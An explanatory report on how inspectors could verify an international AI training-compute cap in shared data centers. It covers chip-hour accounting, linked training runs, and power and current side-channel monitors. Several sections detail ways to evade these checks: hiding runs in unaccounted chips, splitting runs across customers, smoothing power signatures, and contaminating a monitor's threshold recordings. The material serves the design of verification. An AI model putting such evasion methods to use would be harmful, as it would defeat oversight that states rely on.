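# What inspectors of declared AI data centers would see of customers' computation

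## Declared data centers, their customers and what each party already knows

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of calculation that may be used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. States that agreed on a cap would want evidence that the others were keeping to it, and under most proposals each state would declare its large AI data centers and open them to inspectors. No international inspection regime of this kind operates as of December 2026. If one did, its inspectors would enter buildings where companies, researchers and government agencies rent many of the chips by the hour. These customers do not expect the data center's operator, much less a foreign official, to read their code or data.

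### Why cap compute, and why declare the chips

Existing laws contain compute thresholds, which trigger duties but do not prohibit anything. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have extra obligations, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that regulators in both places relied on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

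Actual caps appear only in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers regard superhuman AI as an extinction risk. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as many operations to train.

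The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they used compute as a proxy. Compute has practical advantages for an inspector because large training runs need big buildings and a lot of electricity, and only a few firms can make the chips. But better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, by a factor of about three each year on the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year.

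The draft treaty would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. (The H100 is a data-center chip from Nvidia. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.) Each state would also hand over a register of its clusters, listing their locations, chip types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. The reasoning is that inspectors cannot check the use of chips they cannot locate, and that the security features in current chips are too weak for remote monitoring. Chips in known places are also easier to shut down if a state breaks the agreement.

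Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. They found that seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only the treaty draft just described would consolidate chips into monitored facilities.

Consolidation would not change who owns the chips. Large data centers would stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster, however, might have to move it into someone else's building and use it over a network, as cloud customers already do. That would add to the confidentiality problem, because organizations that now keep their chips on their own premises would become tenants in an inspected building.

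### Training, inference and the arithmetic of a cap

The core of an AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model to produce an answer, without changing the weights. The draft treaty defines training as any process that optimizes the weights, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Ordinary inference on existing models would stay legal. Some rules now under discussion would allow only inference. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) says that a limit on the size of training is arguably harder to check than a complete halt. Either way, inspectors would face chips that can do both training and inference, and both often happen in the same building.

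The compute that goes into a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second. Utilization is the share of that peak the chips achieve, typically 20 to 60 percent when training language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and because some steps cannot start until others finish. Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit numbers.

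Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate they reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Scher and colleagues use this to justify leaving clusters of that size undeclared. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a much larger run, of 10²⁶ operations, needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. That estimate is on the high side, since about 38,000 chips would be enough at the 16-bit peak speed given above. Careful calculations can easily differ by that much if they assume different speeds.

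A developer can also get this number by multiplying the model's active weights by the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from) and then by six. The European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* sets out both methods. They usually agree to within a factor of two. The token method requires the size of the model and of its training data, which developers guard closely, whereas the hardware method requires chip counts and hours, which the data center's operator already has. The hardware method doesn't show what the computation was for, because one large training run, a hundred small ones and a month of chatbot answers can all come to the same total.

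### Who is in the building

Suppose a hospital sends patient notes to a medical software firm to be summarized. The firm runs its model on chips that it rents from a cloud company, in a data center in a third country. In inspection terms, the cloud company is the operator, the software firm is its customer, and the hospital and its patients are the customer's end users. The country where the data center is located is the host state. The chip maker, usually Nvidia, designed the hardware, and its keys may be used to authenticate it. There can also be resellers between the operator and the customer.

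A treaty adds the inspectorate, the body the inspectors report to. It could be a national regulator, an international agency or a rival government. Under the draft treaty, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be present at the training facility and approve any run above 10²² operations. Technical papers call the inspectorate the verifier, and they call the operator and host state together the prover, because they must prove that they are complying.

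The largest operators are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, with Oracle, IBM and CoreWeave among the smaller ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes their common pricing model, in which they charge by the chip-hour (one chip in use for one hour) and charge separately for storage and network use. Operators therefore have to measure each customer's chip, storage and network use to bill them.

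### What an ordinary operator sees

Heim and colleagues worked out what operators collect by reading published privacy policies and interviewing six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Kind of record | Examples | Does the operator hold it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
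| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine measurements | How busy the chips and their memory are | At some operators | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Content of the work | Code, data, training settings | Normally no | Not applicable |

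Billing records are the most useful evidence for checking a compute cap, because every operator keeps them and they are hard to fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a reporting scheme based on them. Operators would multiply each customer's billed chip-hours by the chips' speed and an assumed utilization, then report the totals twice a year to the US agency that administers export controls or to accredited auditors. A customer could evade the scheme by renting from several operators at once, since each sees only its own share, so operators would probably need a shared platform to pool their figures. Even a perfect total would show only the most training a customer could have done with the chips, because some of them may have sat idle or run inference.

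Operators do not normally see customers' code, training data or weights, or the prompts that end users type, partly because of technical design and partly because of policy. Operators promise not to open customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep the system working or to comply with the law, and they typically audit their own staff's access. Encrypted execution on the chip could block much of the access that operators now only promise to avoid. Without it, the national law that applies a treaty to operators could compel them to open customer data.

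When the operator is itself an AI developer, as Google and Meta are, its internal records can be far more detailed, because the work is its own rather than an outside customer's. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sketch a log that records each job's type, user, chip type, chip-hours, model and data. One sample entry, for a research job of 96,000 chip-hours, includes the names of the employee, the training script and the dataset. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports.

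A developer that runs its own data center would give inspectors more detail than a cloud firm would, but its reports would be less independent. A cloud firm has little to gain from misstating a customer's chip-hours, whereas a developer under a compute cap would be reporting on its own compliance. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that a company should not escape oversight by labeling its own jobs as internal use. Some companies both train their own models and rent chips to competing developers.

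### What could leak, and who would pay for it

Four kinds of sensitive information come up whenever people discuss inspection: the content of the work, metadata about it, the customer's identity and the facility's security.

Content means code, data, weights and prompts. Anyone who copies an AI developer's weights has the finished product and can run the model without paying for the training. Stolen training code reveals the developer's methods. Leaked data and prompts can hurt people who never dealt with the data center, like the patients in the example above. For every run above 10²² operations, the draft treaty would give inspectors supervised access to all the training code and data, and it anticipates that this material will include health records, bank data, trade secrets and classified information. It would require access logs and forbid inspectors to carry data or storage devices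 out of the building.

Metadata covers a job's size, timing, duration and power draw. Disclosing it harms mostly the customer, since a competitor who learns that a very large job began in March can guess that a new model is coming. Heim and colleagues caution that some metadata, if collected in fine enough detail, could also expose parts of the underlying data.

A customer's identity is sensitive when the fact that it rents computing is itself a secret. An intelligence agency may not want a foreign inspectorate to know which building it uses, and a drug company may not want to reveal that it has suddenly rented 5,000 chips. The operator could also lose business if such customers moved elsewhere to avoid disclosure. Operators generally know who pays them, and customer-identification rules would make that knowledge more reliable, but giving it to an inspectorate would be an additional disclosure.

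Facility security information includes floor plans, camera positions, firewall settings and the versions of the software that runs the machines. A leak of these details exposes every customer in the building, as well as the host state. Heim and colleagues judge that good current practice stops most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. Adversaries who want to harm a rival may also pay more attention to data centers in future, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The draft treaty makes some allowance for these risks, in that foreign inspectors might have less physical access to the most sensitive sites and rely more on automated measurement there.

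### The two tasks of inspection

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide checking an agreement into two tasks. The first is to establish that the declared uses of the chips are what the operator says they are, and that the rules permit them. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared uses, whether on spare chips inside a known data center or at a hidden site. Finding hidden sites depends on satellites, sales records and informants. Inside a declared data center, the second task consists of accounting for every chip.

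A facility with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours to offer over a 30-day month. If the declared jobs add up to 6.5 million, the missing 700,000, less than a tenth of the month's capacity, may be idle time or repairs, or they may be a concealed training run. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization, they would supply about 10²⁴ operations, which is all the draft treaty allows for one model. Separate customers may also be working on the same project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that one actor may be coordinating all of a cloud's customers, with a large job split among them.

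To confirm that a declared job is genuine, an inspector may have to look closely at one customer's confidential content. Ruling out undeclared jobs requires less detail about each customer but some information about all of them, including those who rent the chips for weather models and have never trained an AI system.

Whether technology can keep both intrusions small is still unsettled. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) thought that states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special-purpose hardware and building a data center that all sides had checked. Baker and colleagues were also hopeful, but noted that many of the tools had not yet been built or stress-tested. In a December 2026 review of recent work, the forum writer David (in Somerville) judged that the tools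 were still not ready and that a treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean switching the data centers off.

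## The facts a compute cap requires inspectors to learn

What inspectors need to know about a customer's work depends on the rule they are checking. To check a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, they need to know how large the runs are. They do not need to know what the model is for, who paid for it or what users type into it, unless those facts help to establish the size. A ban on using AI for fraud would require them to learn the purpose of the computation, which nobody can judge from a count of chips.

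The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists properties that states could check now or soon, though few rules would require checking all of them. The properties include the amount of compute, its division between training and inference, the location of the chips, the origin of training data and compliance with safety evaluations.

Inspectors need some facts only to check what the operator has declared. For example, an operator could label a training run as inference. Inspectors could catch this by rerunning part of the job, which requires its code and inputs. A sealed machine could do the rerun and report only whether the results matched, so no inspector would have to read the code or inputs. The table marks such facts "for sample checks".

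| Fact | Chips switched off | Inference only | No training run above X operations | Approved models only | Banned uses, or limits on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip-hours | Only that they are zero | Yes | Yes, for each run | Yes | Yes, for each purpose |
| Type of workload | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Links between runs | No | No, if training is banned everywhere | Yes | No | For research limits |
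| Model identity | No | Only that the weights stay fixed | Only which earlier run it continues | Yes | Often |
| Code | No | For sample checks | For sample checks | For sample checks | For research limits |
| Training data | No | No | For sample checks | No | For research limits |
| Prompts | No | For sample checks | For sample checks | For sample checks | For banned uses |
| Customer names | No | No | Only if nothing else reveals the links | No | Where permission depends on the user |

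Inspectors need the chip count to check compliance with any of the rules, because the easiest way to break one is to use chips that inspectors don't know about. Lifland gives the example of a rule that makes a developer wait before using a new model internally. The rule doesn't mention compute, yet auditors would have to account for all of the developer's chips to be sure that none was running the model early.

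### What each rule adds

A rule that chips stay off is the simplest to check, because inspectors only need to count the machines and confirm that they draw no power. These checks would not expose customers' secrets, but the rule would prevent customers from using the computing they rent.

An inference-only rule would let much of the business resume. Inspectors would need evidence that nobody is changing any model's weights, but a customer could still run a model that nobody else has seen. Lui defines the task more strictly, as establishing that the chips run only inference from permitted models, which would also require inspectors to check which model is running.

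Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims a developer might one day prove: that certain chips are doing only inference, that the model on them has passed particular tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. The last claim goes well beyond a compute cap, which lets developers choose their code and data as long as the training run stays within the limit.

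An approved-models rule has to apply to exact weights, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards a developer trained into a model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use. Fifteen already rely on commercial technology, but Ansari found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, the case that matters most for a treaty between rivals.

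Checking for banned uses involves examining customers' prompts. Cankaya suggests a possible list of such uses in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI. The list includes covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping people without special approval in fields such as biological weapons. To check for that last use, the checker has to know who the user is as well as what they asked.

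Even here, inspectors might not need to collect the conversations. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) proposes that every request pass through required filters and access controls before it reaches the model. Inspectors would then check that the required software is running. They would still depend on how well the filter distinguishes a fraudster from a novelist writing about fraud.

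Limits on AI research require inspectors to learn the most. Dean and Larsen propose that developers separate research that improves AI capabilities from other work, and they would cap that research, for instance at 15 percent of a company's compute. Their proposed job log would also show which AI agent started a research job and what further jobs followed from it. For inference, the company would record whether the outputs are later used in training, and it would keep transcripts unless the customer has a no-retention agreement. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely, so someone has to look at the work and judge whether it qualifies.

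AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and compute records. This access would cover every column of the table without new technology. But the proposal is aimed at a few AI developers. In a rented data center, equivalent access would let inspectors read the code and correspondence of tenants who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

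### Runs that continue earlier runs

A compute cap falls in the middle of this range, and its difficult requirement is that inspectors learn whether training runs are linked. Suppose a customer carries out two training runs of 6 × 10²³ operations each, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁴, under a cap of 10²⁴. If the runs produce two separate models, both are legal. If the second run starts from the weights that the first one produced, the final model has had 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations of training and exceeds the cap. The chip-hours and the bill are the same in both cases, so inspectors can't use them to tell which one occurred.

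Inspectors who see only each customer's total can also miss a violation. One company could do the first run and pass the weights to another company for the second, and neither would have used more than 6 × 10²³ operations.

Many customers can also share one run at the same time. Import AI's newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes one such run, Covenant 72B. About twenty participants around the world, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, jointly trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Multiplying weights by tokens by six gives 4.8 × 10²³ operations, or about 2.4 × 10²² per participant. With fifty participants, each share would have been just under 10²², the level below which the MIRI draft treaty requires no approval or monitoring.

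The quantity that a cap restricts is therefore a running total that follows the model:

training total of a model = operations in this run + training total of the model it started from

For a run that starts from random numbers, the second term is zero. If a developer merges several models into one, all of their totals count. Models that passed the limit before the treaty took effect need a separate allowance. Otherwise, anyone who fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 would be in breach from the first step.

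Inspectors can follow this total without learning what the model does. In the simplest scheme, the operator makes a commitment to the weights at the start and end of every run, and the inspectors look for matches between runs. But changing one weight slightly produces an entirely different commitment, so a cheater could disguise a continued run as a new one. Requiring each customer to account for its starting weights would be safer. The customer could point to an earlier declared run or show that a random-number generator produced the weights from a known seed (a starting value from which anyone can generate the same numbers again). The customer would have to explain any other origin.

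Links between sites are harder to check. Participants in a shared training run have to exchange updates, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests restricting the connections that carry them. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and very slow ones to the outside, fast enough for text answers but too slow for training updates. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but no access to the code. But better methods of distributed training could work over slower connections. For cases where training across several buildings is allowed, a reader commenting on the online version of Cankaya's draft suggested fingerprinting the data that leaves one monitored site and matching it with what arrives at the next.

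Some inference also belongs in the total. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are ordinary inference, but their scores are used to update its weights. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference compute on AI governance depend on whether it improves products for outside users or goes into more elaborate training inside the lab. If a treaty counts the attempts as training, which seems reasonable, inspectors also need to know which inference jobs feed a training run.

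A developer can also train a new model on an older model's answers. The new model starts from fresh weights, so the formula doesn't add the older model's compute to its total. To close this loophole, treaty drafters would have to let inspectors ask where the training data came from.

### How large a gap can hide a run

Even with perfect records of declared runs, inspectors would still have to account for the chip-hours that nobody declared. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them. The remaining 100 chips could together do 10¹⁷ operations per second, which would total 8.6 × 10²³ operations in 100 days and pass 10²⁴ on day 116.

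That assumes the chips run at their peak, which doesn't happen in practice. At 40 percent utilization, the same chips need about 290 days. A cheater with ten months could still complete the run within a margin of error that is small by most accounting standards.

The cap of 10²⁴ operations comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At 40 percent utilization, the 100 missing chips would pass the draft's lower threshold of 10²² in about three days. The cap is close to the amount of computation used to train useful models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

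The share of a site's capacity that can safely go missing is:

tolerable gap = cap ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time)

Over a year at 40 percent utilization, this comes to about 0.8 percent for the data center with 10,000 chips and 0.08 percent for one with 100,000. A state that combined gaps at several sites would need even less from each. The 100 missing chips, however, would need almost 80 years to reach a cap of 10²⁶.

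Dean and Larsen estimate that robust auditing could limit error to about 6 percent, even against a company trying hard to cheat. That may be good enough for the rule they have in mind, which limits a company's research to a share of its compute. It would be far from enough on its own under the draft treaty, because 6 percent of the chip-hours at the 10,000-chip site could supply a 10²⁴ run in 48 days.

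Some missing capacity is easier to exploit than the rest. Random errors in monthly readings partly cancel out over a year, while a meter that always reads 1 percent low misses the same share of use every month. Spare minutes scattered over thousands of machines are also awkward to use for training. But inspectors dealing with a state should assume that it will look for the most convenient gap and keep using it. At a cap as low as 10²⁴, they would need to check the leftover chips directly, for example by seeing that the chips are switched off or have no connection fast enough for training.

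### Totals or a record of every job

Researchers disagree about how detailed the evidence should be. Baker and colleagues confine their checks to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller users. In one of their approaches, inspectors test whether the declared jobs are genuine and then whether the compute those jobs used adds up to the total expected from the building's sensor readings.

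Cankaya expects totals, such as the number of operations that went into a model or the share of a site's time spent on training versus inference, to be too coarse to reveal much about whether anyone is covertly developing or using AI against the rules. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every forward pass (each time a model processes an input) and ties it to the hardware and the time. The operator would keep the records, and inspectors would hold only commitments to them. Random samples would go to a sealed environment for checking.

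The table supports this for most of the rules Cankaya considers. The draft gives examples about approved models and forbidden uses, and treats an approved model put to a forbidden use as the hardest violation to catch. Knowing the total number of operations does not help inspectors detect that violation.

A compute cap alone restricts the total computation used for each model, so inspectors do not need to learn about each forward pass. The underlying records may still need to exist, because an operator could invent a total and nobody could test it without records to sample. Baker and colleagues write that most of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule, and consists of identifying which models, data and code an operator used.

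The two sides still disagree about how much activity the records must cover, but the height of the cap matters more than either side's general position. Inspectors could ignore small jobs and small gaps without much risk under a cap of 10²⁶, but not under a cap of 10²⁴, where Cankaya's case for recording everything becomes much stronger. Cankaya acknowledges that the plan is ambitious and asks readers whether it is "trying too much".

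### Inference first, training later

Another dispute is about which kind of check to build first. AI 2040's *Plan A* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. According to Lui, the scenario's verification plan puts inference-only checks first and verified training second. Lui accepts that work on inference-only checks is useful but warns against devoting most technical and political effort to it.

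On engineering grounds, the table supports AI 2040's order. If all training is forbidden, inspectors only need to know that a model's weights aren't changing. They don't have to trace which earlier models it was built from or add up the operations used to train it.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes some blunt ways to do so. Governments could require machines to wipe their memory every few minutes, which would erase an updated model before the developer had finished loading it. They could also have samples of the output recomputed, which would leave less than 0.01 percent of the outgoing capacity for hidden messages. Recomputation is meant to stop a developer from generating reinforcement-learning attempts under cover of ordinary inference and smuggling them out to train on elsewhere. The author thinks either measure would probably make training infeasible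 with current algorithms, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, unless AI greatly sped up the research.

Memory wipes would tell an inspector nothing about a customer's prompts. Recomputation would require some machine to process a sample of them.

Inference-only checks cannot verify a compute cap, because a cap allows training. Applied across a whole data center, these checks would enforce a stricter rule that bans training, and a software firm could not fine-tune a small medical model there, which the MIRI draft allows. Lui warns persuasively that if states build only the inference tools, they may end up choosing the stricter rule because it is the one they can check.

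A data center could reduce the conflict by dividing its chips into two sections. Customers who only run finished models would use one, under inference-only checks. Customers who train models would use the other, where inspectors need to know about links and run sizes. Data transfers between the sections would need close control. This would spare most inference customers the more detailed questions, but it would also show inspectors which customers train models.

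### Exempting small customers

Size thresholds are the simplest protection for people who are not building frontier AI. The draft treaty exempts runs below 10²² operations. At 40 percent utilization, that is about 7,000 chip-hours on chips like those in the example, enough for a good deal of academic and commercial work.

Baker and colleagues chose a scope that exempts much more computation. Two thousand such chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times what the MIRI draft allows. Inspectors who looked only at activities of that size would protect almost everyone's privacy but miss runs that the draft prohibits. The scope suits a rule about the largest developers, but a treaty with a lower cap would have to cover smaller activities.

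Even if only runs well below the cap are exempt, small runs can be linked into a large one. One hundred runs of 10²² operations, each starting where the previous one stopped, add up to 10²⁴. Spreading them over many customers would make them look like ordinary small jobs. Exempting whole buildings carries the same risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with about 5,000 chips could be combined for a covert run, and concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

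Each participant in Covenant 72B would probably have exceeded the draft's limit for undeclared clusters, which is 16 H100s or the equivalent. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so each participant's eight B200s were equivalent to about 18 H100s. With seven B200s each, they would have been slightly below the limit.

Small customers could therefore keep most of their exemption. They would not have to reveal the size, code or data of their runs, but they would have to show that the starting weights were new or came from a permitted source. A university group training a model from scratch could show that its starting weights were new without saying what the model was for.

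### Yes-or-no answers in place of numbers

Many of the numbers in the table give more detail than inspectors strictly need. To check a run's size, they need to know only whether the model's training total is below the cap, which doesn't reveal whether the developer used 2 percent of its allowance or 98 percent. With two thresholds, as in the MIRI draft, inspectors would learn which of three bands the model falls into.

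The same approach works for the whole site. Inspectors could ask whether the declared jobs leave too few chip-hours for a prohibited run, without needing to know how busy the data center is, which would be useful to competitors. A yes-or-no question would also work for linked runs, provided that something keeps the hidden running total and adds to it each time a model is trained further. For an approved-models rule, inspectors could ask whether a model is on the list without learning which one it is, although a short list would make guessing easy.

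Inspectors can't rely on a short answer for chip counts, because everything else depends on knowing the building's capacity, and they have to establish that by counting. The purpose of a computation is also hard to reduce to a short answer. A program could report "no banned use found", but somebody has to decide what counts as capabilities research or fraud, and a person would probably need to read the material in doubtful cases.

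Repeated questions about whether a run exceeds a limit can reveal its size, even if a single answer would not. If inspectors could pick a new limit each time they asked, ten answers would narrow the size to about a thousandth of the original range. If they asked every day about the same limit, the date the answer changed would show how fast training was going. To prevent this, the parties would need to fix the limits and the timing of the questions in advance.

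They would also need to agree on what happens after a failed check. Cankaya notes that a failure may result from cheating, a stray cosmic ray or a software error, and proposes a set procedure in which the operator discloses more at each stage until the cause is clear. A customer with a legal run could therefore have to show its code because of a fault in someone else's equipment.

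## What power, current and network measurements show

Inspectors can often tell training from inference without reading any of the customer's code or data, because the two use electricity and networks differently. In tests published in 2026, researchers told them apart with about 97 or 98 percent accuracy. But the tests used single chips, single machines or simulated data, and nobody has published a test on a shared commercial cluster. The same measurements are much worse at showing how much computation took place, which is what a compute cap limits.

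### Why training stands out

Developers train large models on many chips that work in sync. In each training step, the chips run the model on some data, calculate how each weight should change, exchange the results and update the weights. They draw more power while calculating than while waiting for the network, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Large groups of chips also tend to start and pause together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, this made the data center's power draw jump by tens of megawatts.

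The power draw of a busy inference service rises and falls less regularly, because users' requests arrive at irregular times. For each request, the model first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill that keeps the chip busy and draws a lot of power. It then produces the answer token by token, a stage called decode, in which the chip spends more time waiting for data from memory.

Training and inference also differ in their network traffic. Chips training one model on separate batches of data have to share their results, but chips answering different users' prompts don't. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes training traffic as many simultaneous medium-to-large flows, and inference traffic as smaller messages that need to arrive quickly. An inspector could see these sizes and timings at a network switch. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*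 (2025) suggests recognizing frontier-scale training by its communication patterns, the number of chips and their steady high throughput.

### Where to put the sensor

The least intrusive place to measure is the building's power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether measurements there can reveal large training runs. It used simulated data because real measurements of whole facilities are proprietary. The software searches five minutes of readings for a rhythm of roughly one cycle per second and follows it if it drifts. When set to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of recordings without a large training run, it detected at least 96 percent of the runs that an operator had not tried to hide. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell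 to about a third.

The best method tested for disguising the rhythm escaped detection in 13 percent of simulated day-long runs. In small-scale training, it needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. Batteries between the meter and the chips could also hide the rhythm by smoothing the power draw at the meter, and operators may install them anyway to protect the grid. Inspectors would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

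A building meter can detect the rhythm of a training run, including one that is legal under a compute cap, but it can't show how large the run is or whose it is.

A sensor on each chip's power cable gives more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a Rogowski coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, using the cable's magnetic field to sense changes in current. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Software reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of which describe how strongly the current varied at different frequencies.

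A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then turned those numbers into a label. It first separated AI from non-AI work, and then training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp built the forest from labeled recordings, and it was 97 percent accurate on models they had left out. The clearest sign of training was a dip in the chip's power draw when it updates the weights, because it is then mostly moving data. When they disguised training, the forest still caught most of the disguised versions at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the hardest one only 48 to 88 percent of the time until they added a rule to detect that dip.

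Chips also have built-in counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier for detecting training was 98.2 percent accurate and mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. Collecting this data adds no overhead, but the operator's software reads the counters and could report false values.

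| Point of measurement | What it covers | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building supply | All customers together | Few sensors, little detail about any one job | Cannot show whose job it is; cooling and other equipment blur the signal |
| Rack supply | A group of machines | Far fewer sensors than chips | Several jobs may overlap |
| Chip's power cable | One chip | Clear signal | Thousands of sensors to install and guard |
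| Counters inside the chip | One chip | No new hardware | The operator can falsify the readings |
| Network switch | Traffic between machines | Shows which machines work together | Misses jobs that fit on one machine |

For routine checks, inspectors need only a label, such as "training, 95 percent likely", with the time and the chip. A device on site could classify the recordings and give them that label without the recordings themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensors off the internet and having inspectors read them on site with the operator present, as nuclear inspectors do. The operator could take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions.

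### Checking chips against declared work

These classifiers need examples of training, including disguised training, and may miss a disguise nobody anticipated. Kimpson (2026) tried the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recording what permitted work looks like and flagging anything else.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 while it ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of prefill, decode and idle time. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of this work only, then used it to score how unusual each new five-second window was. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5 percent of a separate set of permitted recordings exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were over the threshold.

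The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings with 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. It detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. (In 47 cases an alarm was already active when the episode began, so the delay comes from the other 141.)

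The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran declared inference for only about 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour. An alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. For example, the check flagged training even when the program discarded every change to the weights.

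The method depends on the reference recordings, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. If they forget to record a declared job, they will soon notice. When Kimpson left prefill and idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

A mistake in the recordings used to set the threshold can go unnoticed. If they include a kind of activity that was missing from the recordings used to fit the model, that activity gets high scores and raises the threshold, so hidden training also scores below it. Kimpson produced this failure by including idle time only in the threshold recordings. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have thought it was working perfectly.

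An operator could cause the same failure by training during the recording session. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of threshold recordings completely concealed one kind of hidden training. Ordinary training still set off the alarm, so a simple test with a known training job would not have exposed the problem. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and test the monitor with training that resembles permitted work as closely as possible. The recordings should also cover several days. In a smaller check, a monitor using references made from a few minutes on one day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of inference on other days.

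### From one chip to a shared cluster

Unlike this experiment, a commercial data center has thousands of chips, and its customers run many models and change their software without notice. Each new kind of job would need a reference recording, or it would look like a violation. Kimpson did not test how the set of reference recordings would grow as operators declared more work.

False alarms would also accumulate across chips. If each chip in a 10,000-chip data center raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 1,100 an hour. A single alarm is too little data to estimate a rate, but the rate would have to be much lower than this for a person to investigate every alarm.

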